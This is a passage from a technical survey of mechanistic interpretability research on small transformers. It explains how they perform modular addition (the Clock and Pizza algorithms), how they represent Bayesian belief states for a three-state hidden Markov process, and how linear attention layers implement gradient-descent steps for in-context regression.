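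A good explanation can also do badly on this test. When the researchers simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the combined error was small in practice, but the proof had to assume that the errors added up in the worst way, which made the guarantee worthless. There may be no short explanation of why such errors don't add up that way. But the test did reveal a gap in the researchers' understanding that the ablations had not. They could not shorten the check of the OV table, apparently because they knew that it copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions but not how.

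Others have since applied the method to modular addition and related tasks, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). People wrote those proofs by hand, which limits how large the models can be. The paper tries to derive such proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that extracts features shared by several layers.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, as a clock does with 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the model outputs its answer at the equals sign. The model has four heads and an MLP with 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero (a ReLU). It was trained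 on 30 per cent of all pairs. It first memorised these and only much later learned to answer the rest, a delay known as grokking.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found places each number on a circle and adds angles. For $7 + 8$ on a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees:

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210° | −0.87 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 7 + 8 | 450°, or 90° | 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 |

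The last row follows from the school formulas for the sum of two angles, where $w$ is the angle per step:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The model then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

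With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score almost as high as the right answer. The model therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where frequency k means that each step is k/113 of a full turn. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, but it scores −0.990 on the one with frequency 35. The model adds up the five scores, and the right answer gets the highest total because only it scores high on every circle. Four other models, trained from different random starting points, used different sets of three or four frequencies.

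The five circles are visible in the weights. The matrix from the neurons to the logits, which is the MLP's output matrix times the unembedding, has approximately rank 10. Its ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix by norm. Along these directions, $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

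### Which sublayer multiplies

The formulas for the sum of two angles multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. No fixed matrix can do this, so the multiplication must happen either in the attention block, where attention weights multiply values, or in the ReLU neurons.

The position of the equals sign gives less than half a per cent of its attention to itself, so each head in effect divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on $a$ is close to

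$$\tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb),$$

with one frequency per head. To see the effect, leave out the sines and suppose that the head carries over the cosine of whatever it attends to. Its output is then

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)^2.$$

Multiplying out the square gives $-2\alpha\cos wa\cos wb$, one of the products the model needs, plus some unneeded squared terms. Such a head therefore computes approximately a degree-2 polynomial in sines and cosines.

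Only two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both follow frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so one gives $a$ the same share of attention that the other gives $b$. Their OV circuits are nearly identical, so their outputs add up to the value for $a$ plus the value for $b$, and the attention patterns cancel out even though each looks meaningful alone. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the attention block therefore seems to supply only sums, leaving the multiplication to the MLP. Nanda and colleagues suspect that training keeps the embeddings small and that the model uses the pair of heads at frequency 42 to enlarge them.

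To test the account, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the model with formulas. A degree-2 polynomial of a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing the neurons with these polynomials raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the parts proportional to $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ lowered the loss by 77 per cent. The original loss was already tiny, so these changes mean little in practice, but they show that the model's performance doesn't depend on what the formulas omit. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

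Removing the attention heads inevitably ruined the model too, because only they can bring $a$ and $b$ to the last position. The replacements show what the MLP outputs, but not how its neurons compute the products.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other models learn it too. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that $a$ and $b$ always get equal weight. Both kinds can reach perfect accuracy.

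With fixed attention, the block can do no more than average the two points. For 7 and 8 on the 12-hour clock, the average is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies at 225 degrees, halfway between 210 and 240. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, or 90, which is again 3. An MLP can double angles using absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons produce absolute values easily. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm because the averages lie inside the circle and each answer owns a pair of slices. It gives the logits

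$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor comes from the length of the average and is a problem when the two points lie opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, $4 + 10$ and $5 + 11$ both average to the centre, although the answers are 2 and 4. When the modulus is prime, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite points are still difficult. A model can compensate by using several circles. A Pizza model was 32.8 per cent accurate when the researchers kept only one of its circles, 91.4 per cent accurate with three, and perfect with six.

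Zhong and colleagues used the first factor to tell the algorithms apart. The logit of the right answer should depend on $a - b$ in a Pizza model but not in a Clock model. On a scale where 0 means full dependence and 1 means none, their fixed-attention model scored 0.17 and their ordinary one 0.85. They also trained models that blended fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention grew, the solutions changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider models the change came at a larger share. These comparisons cover only models that arrange numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues found that 34 per cent of their one-layer models did this, and they left the others largely unexplained.

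If they are right, two networks can solve the same task equally well while one uses its attention block to multiply and the other uses it only to collect the inputs. Nanda and colleagues' finding about heads would then apply to their networks but not necessarily to others, and one could not infer a block's role from the task. The task also does not require learned attention. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that a network can add perfectly from an unweighted sum of the input tokens.

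Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step by running every input through the MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons achieve it in fixed-attention models. Each neuron receives mainly a wave with some phase $\phi$, and its effect on the logits is a wave with phase $2\phi$. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

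$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues used the formula to bound the MLP's error from its weights without trying every input pair, which meets the standard Gross and colleagues had set. Yip and colleagues also found that the models use secondary frequencies, twice the main ones, to compensate where $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. This makes a Pizza model's logits look more like a Clock's, so the logits are a less reliable sign of which algorithm a model uses than they first seemed.

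### Whether trained models use the Clock

An overlapping group of researchers has since challenged the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025). They found that, with both fixed and learned attention, the input to each first-layer neuron before the ReLU was almost always a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no products. Replacing the neurons' inputs with such sums generally left accuracy intact, so any products from the attention block were not essential in these models.

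They describe all the solutions as versions of one algorithm. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around its circle, and only the right answer is in the favoured group at every frequency. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13.

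*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained models gave similar results. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

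That conclusion is probably too strong. Their theorem rules out the Clock only if the neurons' inputs contain no products, so their argument depends on how well that assumption holds. Their new models also differed from Nanda and colleagues' model, with a modulus of 59 instead of 113, twice as many neurons, and 90 per cent of the pairs in training instead of 30. Similar MLP inputs also do not by themselves explain why the logits of Zhong and colleagues' two models differed so much.

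The findings conflict less with the original analysis than the researchers suggest. They contrast their simple waves with Nanda and colleagues' degree-2 neurons, but Nanda and colleagues described the neurons after the ReLU, which creates products when it acts on a sum of waves, so both descriptions can be correct. Together they suggest that the MLP does most of the multiplying even when attention is trainable, and that the attention block helps with a few frequencies at most.

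The Clock is still the usual description. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) presents it as the mechanism of Nanda and colleagues' model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports signs of a similar method in large language models, but could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and notes that Nanda and colleagues could not either.

Models trained on multiplication modulo a prime had seemed to use all frequencies at once, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of a single base, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Listing the numbers by exponent turned the problem into addition on a circle again.

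*Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer model that sometimes has to look up the numbers assigned to variables before adding them. The model's attention patterns locate the numbers, and the second layer's OV circuit and MLP add them. Learned attention is useful in this task because the numbers vary in position, whereas in the one-layer models $a$ and $b$ always occupy the first two positions.

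## One layer trained on a hidden Markov process

Unlike the arithmetic tasks, where every input has one right answer, a hidden Markov process leaves even a perfect predictor uncertain, but a researcher who knows the process can calculate exactly how uncertain the predictor should be. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses such a process to work out what an attention block would have to do, and compares the result with trained one-layer transformers that have an attention block and an MLP.

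### A process with three hidden states

The process, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits one of three tokens. State A emits token 0 with probability $\alpha$ and tokens 1 and 2 with probability $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$ each. Similarly, state B emits token 1 with probability $\alpha$, state C emits token 2 with probability $\alpha$, and both emit each of their other two tokens with probability $\beta$.

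States persist when $x$ is small. Tokens identify the state almost completely when $\alpha$ is close to 1 and give no information about it when $\alpha = 1/3$. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the process stays in its state 70 per cent of the time and emits that state's own token 60 per cent of the time.

For each token $z$, a matrix $T^{(z)}$ gives the probability of moving from one state (row) to another (column) and emitting $z$ on arrival. For token 0 with these settings,

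$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry, for example, is the probability of staying in A, 0.7, times the probability that A emits 0, which is 0.6.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Someone who sees only the tokens can never be sure of the state. The best they can do is keep a belief state, which is a probability for each of A, B and C. These probabilities sum to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. The centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is the stationary distribution $\pi$, which is the right belief before any token has appeared.

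Bayes' rule turns the old belief $\eta$ into a new one after each token:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator adds up the three entries of the numerator, so the new belief sums to one again. Suppose the first token is 0. The belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Before the second token the state may move, so the forecast is (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the second token is also 0, we multiply by the chance that each state emits it:

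| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chance of emitting 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.288 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.392 | 0.735 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The second 0 raised A's probability from 0.48 to 0.735. The size of that increase depended on the existing forecast, so the update cannot treat the tokens separately. A single attention block cannot run this recurrence, just as it cannot run the one for the lift that ignores some commands.

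If we plot the belief after every possible sequence, the points form a fractal, because each new token applies the same three maps to the whole set of earlier beliefs. This arrangement is the belief-state geometry of the process.

### Belief-state geometry in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a four-layer transformer with one head per layer. They trained it on ten-token Mess3 sequences, with $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. Then they calculated the exact belief for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the belief's three probabilities. The projected activations reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

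The fit was not an artefact of projecting 64 dimensions onto two. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs worked almost as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training.

For Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-token prediction contain the same information. If $k$ is a state and also stands for that state's own token, then

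$$\Pr(\text{next token} = k) - \tfrac13 = (\alpha - \beta)(1 - 3x)\left(\eta_k - \tfrac13\right).$$

The correct predictions therefore form a copy of the belief triangle, shrunk to 66 per cent of its size. Any network that predicts well must have this information just before the unembedding. The result is still not trivial, since the residual stream only has to give the logits linearly, and these are logarithms of the probabilities. But in Mess3, a probe of the final layer cannot distinguish beliefs about hidden states from predictions about tokens, because any change in belief also changes the next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues used another process, random-random-XOR, to separate the two. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses the same problem in larger models by shifting the belief in a direction that leaves the next-token prediction unchanged.

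The encoding also seems to remain only approximately Bayesian. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers of the same design for ten times as long as the original. Both the predictions and the encoding of beliefs improved smoothly. In one run a hundred times as long as the original, the belief probe's error started to rise again and then appeared to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite network converges to a nearby representation that it can compute, passing close to the Bayesian one on the way.

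Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses what their regression found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so on the same trained network. They moved the activations by the amount that a probe associates with a given change in belief, then checked whether the predictions changed as that belief implies:

| Probe | Error in reading beliefs | Error of predictions after the change |
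|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

Ordinary regression predicted the beliefs best, but steering with the plane it found hardly changed the output. It weights each direction in the activations by the direction's covariance with the belief divided by the direction's variance, so directions in which the activations barely vary can get enormous weights. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found a different plane, and steering with that one changed the output almost as Bayes' rule predicts. So the network uses a plane of beliefs, but not the one ordinary regression finds. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by how well the steering worked. They intervened right before the unembedding, so their test shows only that the plane controls the output and doesn't show how the layers computed the beliefs.

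### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Piotrowski and colleagues asked what belief update a first-layer attention block could compute, given that it can only add up separate contributions from the source tokens. Their answer starts from the stationary distribution and adds an independent correction for each token so far:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} \big[\Pr(\text{state at } d \mid \text{token at } s) - \pi\big]$$

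Each bracket is the change in belief that would be correct if only the token at $s$ had been observed. The paper calls this a constrained belief update.

Bayes' rule gives the bracket for the newest token. All three states are equally likely beforehand, so $\Pr(\text{state} \mid 0) = (\alpha, \beta, \beta)$, and the correction is $c(0) = (\alpha, \beta, \beta) - \pi$.

For an older token we have to allow for the moves since then. If state A has probability $p$, one move changes it to

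$$(1-2x)\,p + x\,(1-p) = x + (1-3x)\,p,$$

and subtracting 1/3 gives $(1-3x)(p - 1/3)$. Every move thus shrinks the distance from the centre by the factor $1-3x$. A token $n$ steps back still points towards the same corner, but its correction is smaller by $(1-3x)^n$:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} (1-3x)^{d-s}\, c(z_s)$$

The number $1-3x$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix $T$ that describes the moves between hidden states when we ignore the tokens. For other processes, $T$ may have several eigenvalues $\lambda$ besides 1. If it is diagonalisable, the correction splits into parts that each shrink at their own rate,

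$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d}\; \sum_{\lambda \ne 1} \lambda^{d-s}\, p(z_s)\, T_\lambda,$$

where $p(z)$ is the belief after seeing only $z$, and $T_\lambda$ picks out the part that $T$ multiplies by $\lambda$. This is the spectral form of the update. Mess3 is unusually simple because its two remaining eigenvalues are equal, so one rate covers the whole triangle. With different rates, the direction of a token's correction would change with distance, and a head cannot do this because its value vector for a given source stays the same for every destination.

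With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the factor is 0.55 and the correction that a 0 makes to the probability of A is $0.6 - 0.333 = 0.267$. After three 0s the sum gives

$$0.333 + 0.267\,(1 + 0.55 + 0.3025) = 0.827.$$

| Tokens | Probability of A, constrained | Probability of A, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A very long run of 0s | 0.926 | 0.818 |

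The constrained update differs from Bayes' rule because it adds 0.267 for every new 0, whatever came before. Under Bayes' rule, the first 0 also adds 0.267, but the second adds only 0.255 and the third 0.234, because A was already the most likely state.

The February 2025 text of the paper contains a slip that affects these numbers. Its main formula uses a conditional matrix for each token, which its appendix defines by rescaling every row of $T^{(z)}$ to sum to one. For token 0, the first column then becomes 0.875, 0.346 and 0.346, and averaging over the three starting states gives

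$$(0.522,\ 0.239,\ 0.239)$$

instead of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Rescaling the rows discards some of the evidence. A 0 is more likely if the process was in A before the move (0.48 against 0.26), so seeing one should also change the belief about the starting state. A second formula in the appendix divides only once, by the total probability of the token, and gives the correct 0.6. The paper treats the two as equivalent for Mess3, but they are not.

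With the rescaled rows, the probability of A would be 0.626 after two 0s and 0.684 after three. The error has little effect on the comparison with trained networks. By symmetry, both versions of the correction point towards the same corner, and one is 71 per cent as long as the other. The predicted shape of the fractal and the decay of the attention weights are the same in both.

### Predictions for the attention block

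To turn the formula into predictions about a network, Piotrowski and colleagues assumed that some linear map $f$ takes the residual stream to the plane of the triangle, with the centre at zero. After the attention block, the vector at position $d$ is the embedding $x_d$ plus the weighted values. If the result is to equal the sum of corrections for every possible sequence, the two sides have to match token by token:

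$$A_{d,s}\, f(v_s) = \zeta^{\,d-s}\, c(z_s) \quad (s < d), \qquad f(x_d) + A_{d,d}\, f(v_d) = c(z_d)$$

Here $\zeta$ stands for $1-3x$. Three predictions follow.

The value $v_s$ is the same for every destination, so all the dependence on distance has to come from the attention weight. Moving the destination one place further away must multiply the weight on a given source by $\zeta$:

$$A_{d+1,s} = \zeta\, A_{d,s}$$

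The values must satisfy

$$f(v_s) = \frac{\zeta}{A_{s+1,s}}\, c(z_s),$$

so all value vectors for the same token are parallel, and a source that gets more attention has a shorter vector. Finally, the embeddings must lie along the same lines:

$$f(x_s) = \left(1 - \frac{\zeta A_{s,s}}{A_{s+1,s}}\right) c(z_s)$$

It may seem that weights which have to sum to one cannot also decay by a fixed factor. They can if the first position takes whatever is left over, as the start token did for the simple average in the first section. For the three 0s with $\zeta = 0.55$, the following weights and values satisfy all the equations, with every embedding at zero:

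| Source position | Weight | Value for state A | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3025 | 0.267 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.2475 | 0.593 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.593 | 0.267 |

The products sum to 0.494, and adding 1/3 gives 0.827 again. The first position gets more weight than the second even though it is further away, but its shorter value vector offsets the extra weight.

The trained models look much like this. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer model for each pair of $x$ and $\alpha$, with learned position embeddings and no start token, and recorded its activations on all sequences of up to ten tokens. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the attention pattern hardly depended on the tokens in the sequence, and the weights decayed by a factor of about $1-3x$ per step. The value vectors clustered by token at the three corners of a triangle. The weight from position 2 to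 position 1 was much larger than the weights between other neighbours, and the value vector at position 1 was correspondingly shorter. The embeddings lay near the centre.

The activations after the attention block formed a fractal when plotted, which visibly differed from the exact belief-state geometry and resembled the constrained one. The researchers found it with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the activations vary most, without using the beliefs. This avoids the problem with ordinary regression, which favours directions that barely vary. But a high-variance direction may not affect the output either, and the researchers compared the weights and activations with formulas without intervening on them.

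The embeddings at the first two positions lie on the predicted lines but point the opposite way, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they do not know why. The equation for the current token therefore cannot hold exactly at those positions, so the attention block's result after one or two tokens is longer or shorter than the constrained belief. The mismatch may be less serious than a wrong sign suggests, because the factor in the embedding formula is exactly zero everywhere in the example above, and when the factor is near zero, a small change in the attention weights is enough to flip its sign.

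The successes are somewhat less impressive because the researchers noticed that the attention weights decayed by about $1-3x$ before they adopted the hypothesis that explains why. The formulas for the values and embeddings also take the attention weights as given. But $1-3x$ comes from the process, with nothing to adjust, and it has to be right for models trained with different values of $x$. The formulas are also specific enough to fail, as they did for the first two embeddings. They apply to models with one or two heads, and Piotrowski and colleagues note that the detailed correspondence no longer holds when the first layer has many heads.

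### When the evidence is too strong for a sum

Probabilities cannot exceed one, but nothing in the constrained update prevents it. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, a single 0 adds 0.517 to the probability of A and the decay factor is 0.85. After two 0s the sum gives

$$0.333 + 0.517\,(1 + 0.85) = 1.289,$$

with −0.145 for each of the other two states. This point lies well outside the triangle, while exact Bayes gives 0.975. Using the rescaled rows from the appendix only delays the problem until the fourth 0.

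We can calculate when this happens. In a long run of 0s, the decaying weights add up to $1/(3x)$, so the value for A approaches

$$\tfrac13 + \frac{\alpha - \tfrac13}{3x}.$$

It stays at or below one only if $\alpha$ is no larger than $1/3 + 2x$. If $\alpha$ is below 1/3, each state emits its own token less often than either of the others, and a similar calculation shows that $\alpha$ must be at least $1/3 - x$. For values of $x$ up to 1/3, these two limits are enough to keep every sequence inside the triangle:

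| $x$ | Lowest $\alpha$ | Highest $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.283 | 0.433 |
| 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.633 |

Piotrowski and colleagues report that the constrained geometry closely matches the activations for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the match gradually worsens outside this range, although the overall structure remains similar. Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, writes in a summary that the geometry fits these activations well, "though not perfectly".

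The reported range is very close to the limits for $x = 0.15$, but this could be a coincidence, since the researchers neither tie the range to a particular $x$ nor explain it by these limits. A plausible link is that a sum outside the triangle has counted overlapping evidence several times. Independent corrections then approximate Bayes' rule poorly, and a different solution would reduce the loss more. Leaving the triangle is not a problem in itself, because the residual stream doesn't have to contain valid probabilities and the MLP can move the point back. If overlapping evidence is the explanation, the range of good fit should become much narrower at $x = 0.05$, which would be easy to check.

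### Negative decay and the second head

When $x$ is larger than 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ becomes negative. At the maximum, $x = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state twice in a row. A 0 one step ago suggests that the process was in A then, which makes A less likely now. A 0 two steps ago makes A slightly more likely again. The corrections therefore need these coefficients:

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
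|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |

A single head cannot produce them, since its weights are never negative and each source has only one value vector.

With two heads there is a simple solution. One head attends to sources an even number of steps back and has value vectors that point towards the token's own corner. The other attends to sources an odd number of steps back, and its value vectors point away from that corner. Within each head, the weight on a source then falls by $\zeta^2$, here 0.25, every time the destination moves two places. The split does not have to be this clean, because only the difference between the two heads matters:

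$$A^{(1)}_{d,s}\,|f(v^{(1)}_s)| - A^{(2)}_{d,s}\,|f(v^{(2)}_s)| \;\propto\; \zeta^{\,d-s}$$

Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in trained two-head models. The heads placed each token at opposite ends of the triangle, and their average attention patterns combined into the predicted alternation. Models with one head predicted worse when $x$ was above 1/3, and at $x = 0.5$ their final activations did not reproduce the belief-state geometry. One layer with two heads predicted well at all the settings they tried.

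This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because comparing one head with two changes the network itself, and the theory specifies the value of $x$ at which the second head becomes necessary. The theory also explains why there are two heads, which would be hard to guess from either attention pattern. At $x = 1/3$, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so earlier tokens carry no useful information for a head to retrieve.

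### What the MLP adds

After the attention block, the MLP moves each position's point from the constrained geometry towards the exact one. In the example with three 0s, it must lower the probability of A from 0.827 to 0.788 with no further input from the earlier tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a smooth warping that stretches some regions, compresses others and keeps distinct regions apart. The final activations closely resembled the exact belief-state geometry across the settings they plotted.

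They give no formula for this warping. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues could explain the MLP as an approximate integral, but there is no comparable account here of what the individual neurons do. It is not even obvious that the point in the triangle gives the MLP enough information. Consider two sequences of four tokens, again with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$:

| Tokens | Constrained belief (A, B, C) | Exact belief (A, B, C) |
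|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.472, 0.464, 0.064 | 0.412, 0.441, 0.147 |

The constrained beliefs for the two sequences almost coincide. In the first sequence, the three older 1s together slightly outweigh the final 0, so the constrained belief ranks B above A, while exact Bayes ranks A above B. The MLP therefore has to swap the order of A and B for both sequences, which means moving two neighbouring points past each other. This would be much easier if the MLP could also read the current token from another part of the residual stream.

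Some of the variance in the activations could carry such information. At these settings, the first two principal components account for 89 per cent of the variance after the attention block, and the third for almost 10 per cent. After the MLP, the first two account for only 77 per cent and the third for 21. The theory does not explain the third component, since both the constrained and the exact beliefs lie in a plane. At $x = 0.5$ and the same $\alpha$, even more of the variance lies outside the first two components, and Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that the alternating corrections may be responsible.

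We also do not know why training arrives at this division of labour. The theory assumes the form of an attention block and derives a good approximation that fits it. It does not show that gradient descent must find that approximation, or that no other approximation would predict as well after correction by an MLP. The published version of the paper extends the analysis to models with more layers, where, according to Piotrowski and colleagues, later layers refine the beliefs further.

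## Linear attention layers as steps of an optimisation method

For the hidden Markov models, one attention block computed an approximate answer and the MLP corrected it. A deeper model could instead improve an approximation by repeating the same step in every layer. Researchers have worked out this idea most fully for linear regression, and with simplified attention blocks, a layer matches a step exactly.

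### Regression inside a prompt

In in-context regression, the prompt contains example pairs, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a query, such as 3. Each pair is an input $x$ and its label $y = wx$, where $w$ is a hidden weight. Here $w$ is 2, so the right answer is 6. Researchers draw a new $w$ for every prompt, so the network cannot store it during training and has to infer it from the pairs. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the network's weights.

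Most of the exact results concern linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

These weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a linear head, unlike an ordinary one, can subtract one source from another and count repeated values.

### One layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent improves a guess for $w$ by moving it against the slope of the error. For $N$ pairs, the squared error and the update with step size $\eta$ are

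$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad w' = w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

If the first guess is 0, one step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a query $x$ is

$$w_1 x = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N (x\, x_i)\, y_i.$$

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this is a linear attention head. The query vector is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the labels $y_i$, and the output matrix supplies the factor $\eta/N$. With the pairs above and a step size of 0.2, the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are 2 and 4. Multiplying each score by its value and adding gives 6 + 24 = 30, and multiplying that by 0.2/2 gives 3. A weight of 1 gives the same prediction for $x = 3$, although the head never computes the weight.

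The next step needs to know how far the new guess is from each label. The first layer has already worked this out, because it runs at every position and subtracts the current prediction from each pair's label. The second layer can then repeat the calculation on what is left:

| | Remaining label, $x=1$ | Remaining label, $x=2$ | Implied weight | Prediction for $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
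| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The query's label starts at 0. The layers subtract from it too, so it becomes −3, then −4.5. Flipping its sign after the last layer gives the prediction. For inputs with several numbers, the only change is that dot products replace the products $x\,x_i$.

The construction assumes that each token holds a whole pair, only the example pairs serve as sources, and there is no causal mask. With a mask, the first layer would lower the first pair's label only to 1.8, because that position could not attend to the second pair. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that masked versions perform a kind of online gradient descent that may never converge to the best solution because its step size does not shrink.

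*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes the general hypothesis that depth corresponds to computation time. Regression suits this hypothesis well because every layer uses all the pairs at once, so the number of layers needed depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. A long chain of order-dependent updates would need a different arrangement, such as combining the updates in a tree.

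### The best single layer

To find out whether training produces this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs, where each input had ten numbers. The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step with the best step size. Its QK and OV products also matched the construction after the researchers corrected for a scale factor that can move freely between the two, which is stronger evidence than a match in predictions alone. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the error unchanged. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, the trained and constructed layers got worse by the same amount. However, a layer trained on a very small fixed set of tasks did not align with gradient descent.

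Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which weights are best. They assumed inputs from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and no noise in the labels. The lowest possible average error for one linear layer then comes from one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which replaces the step size with a matrix:

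$$w' = w - A\,\nabla L(w), \qquad A = \left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}\, I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the input variances. The matrix takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary little. For two pairs of single numbers with variance 2.5, it reduces to

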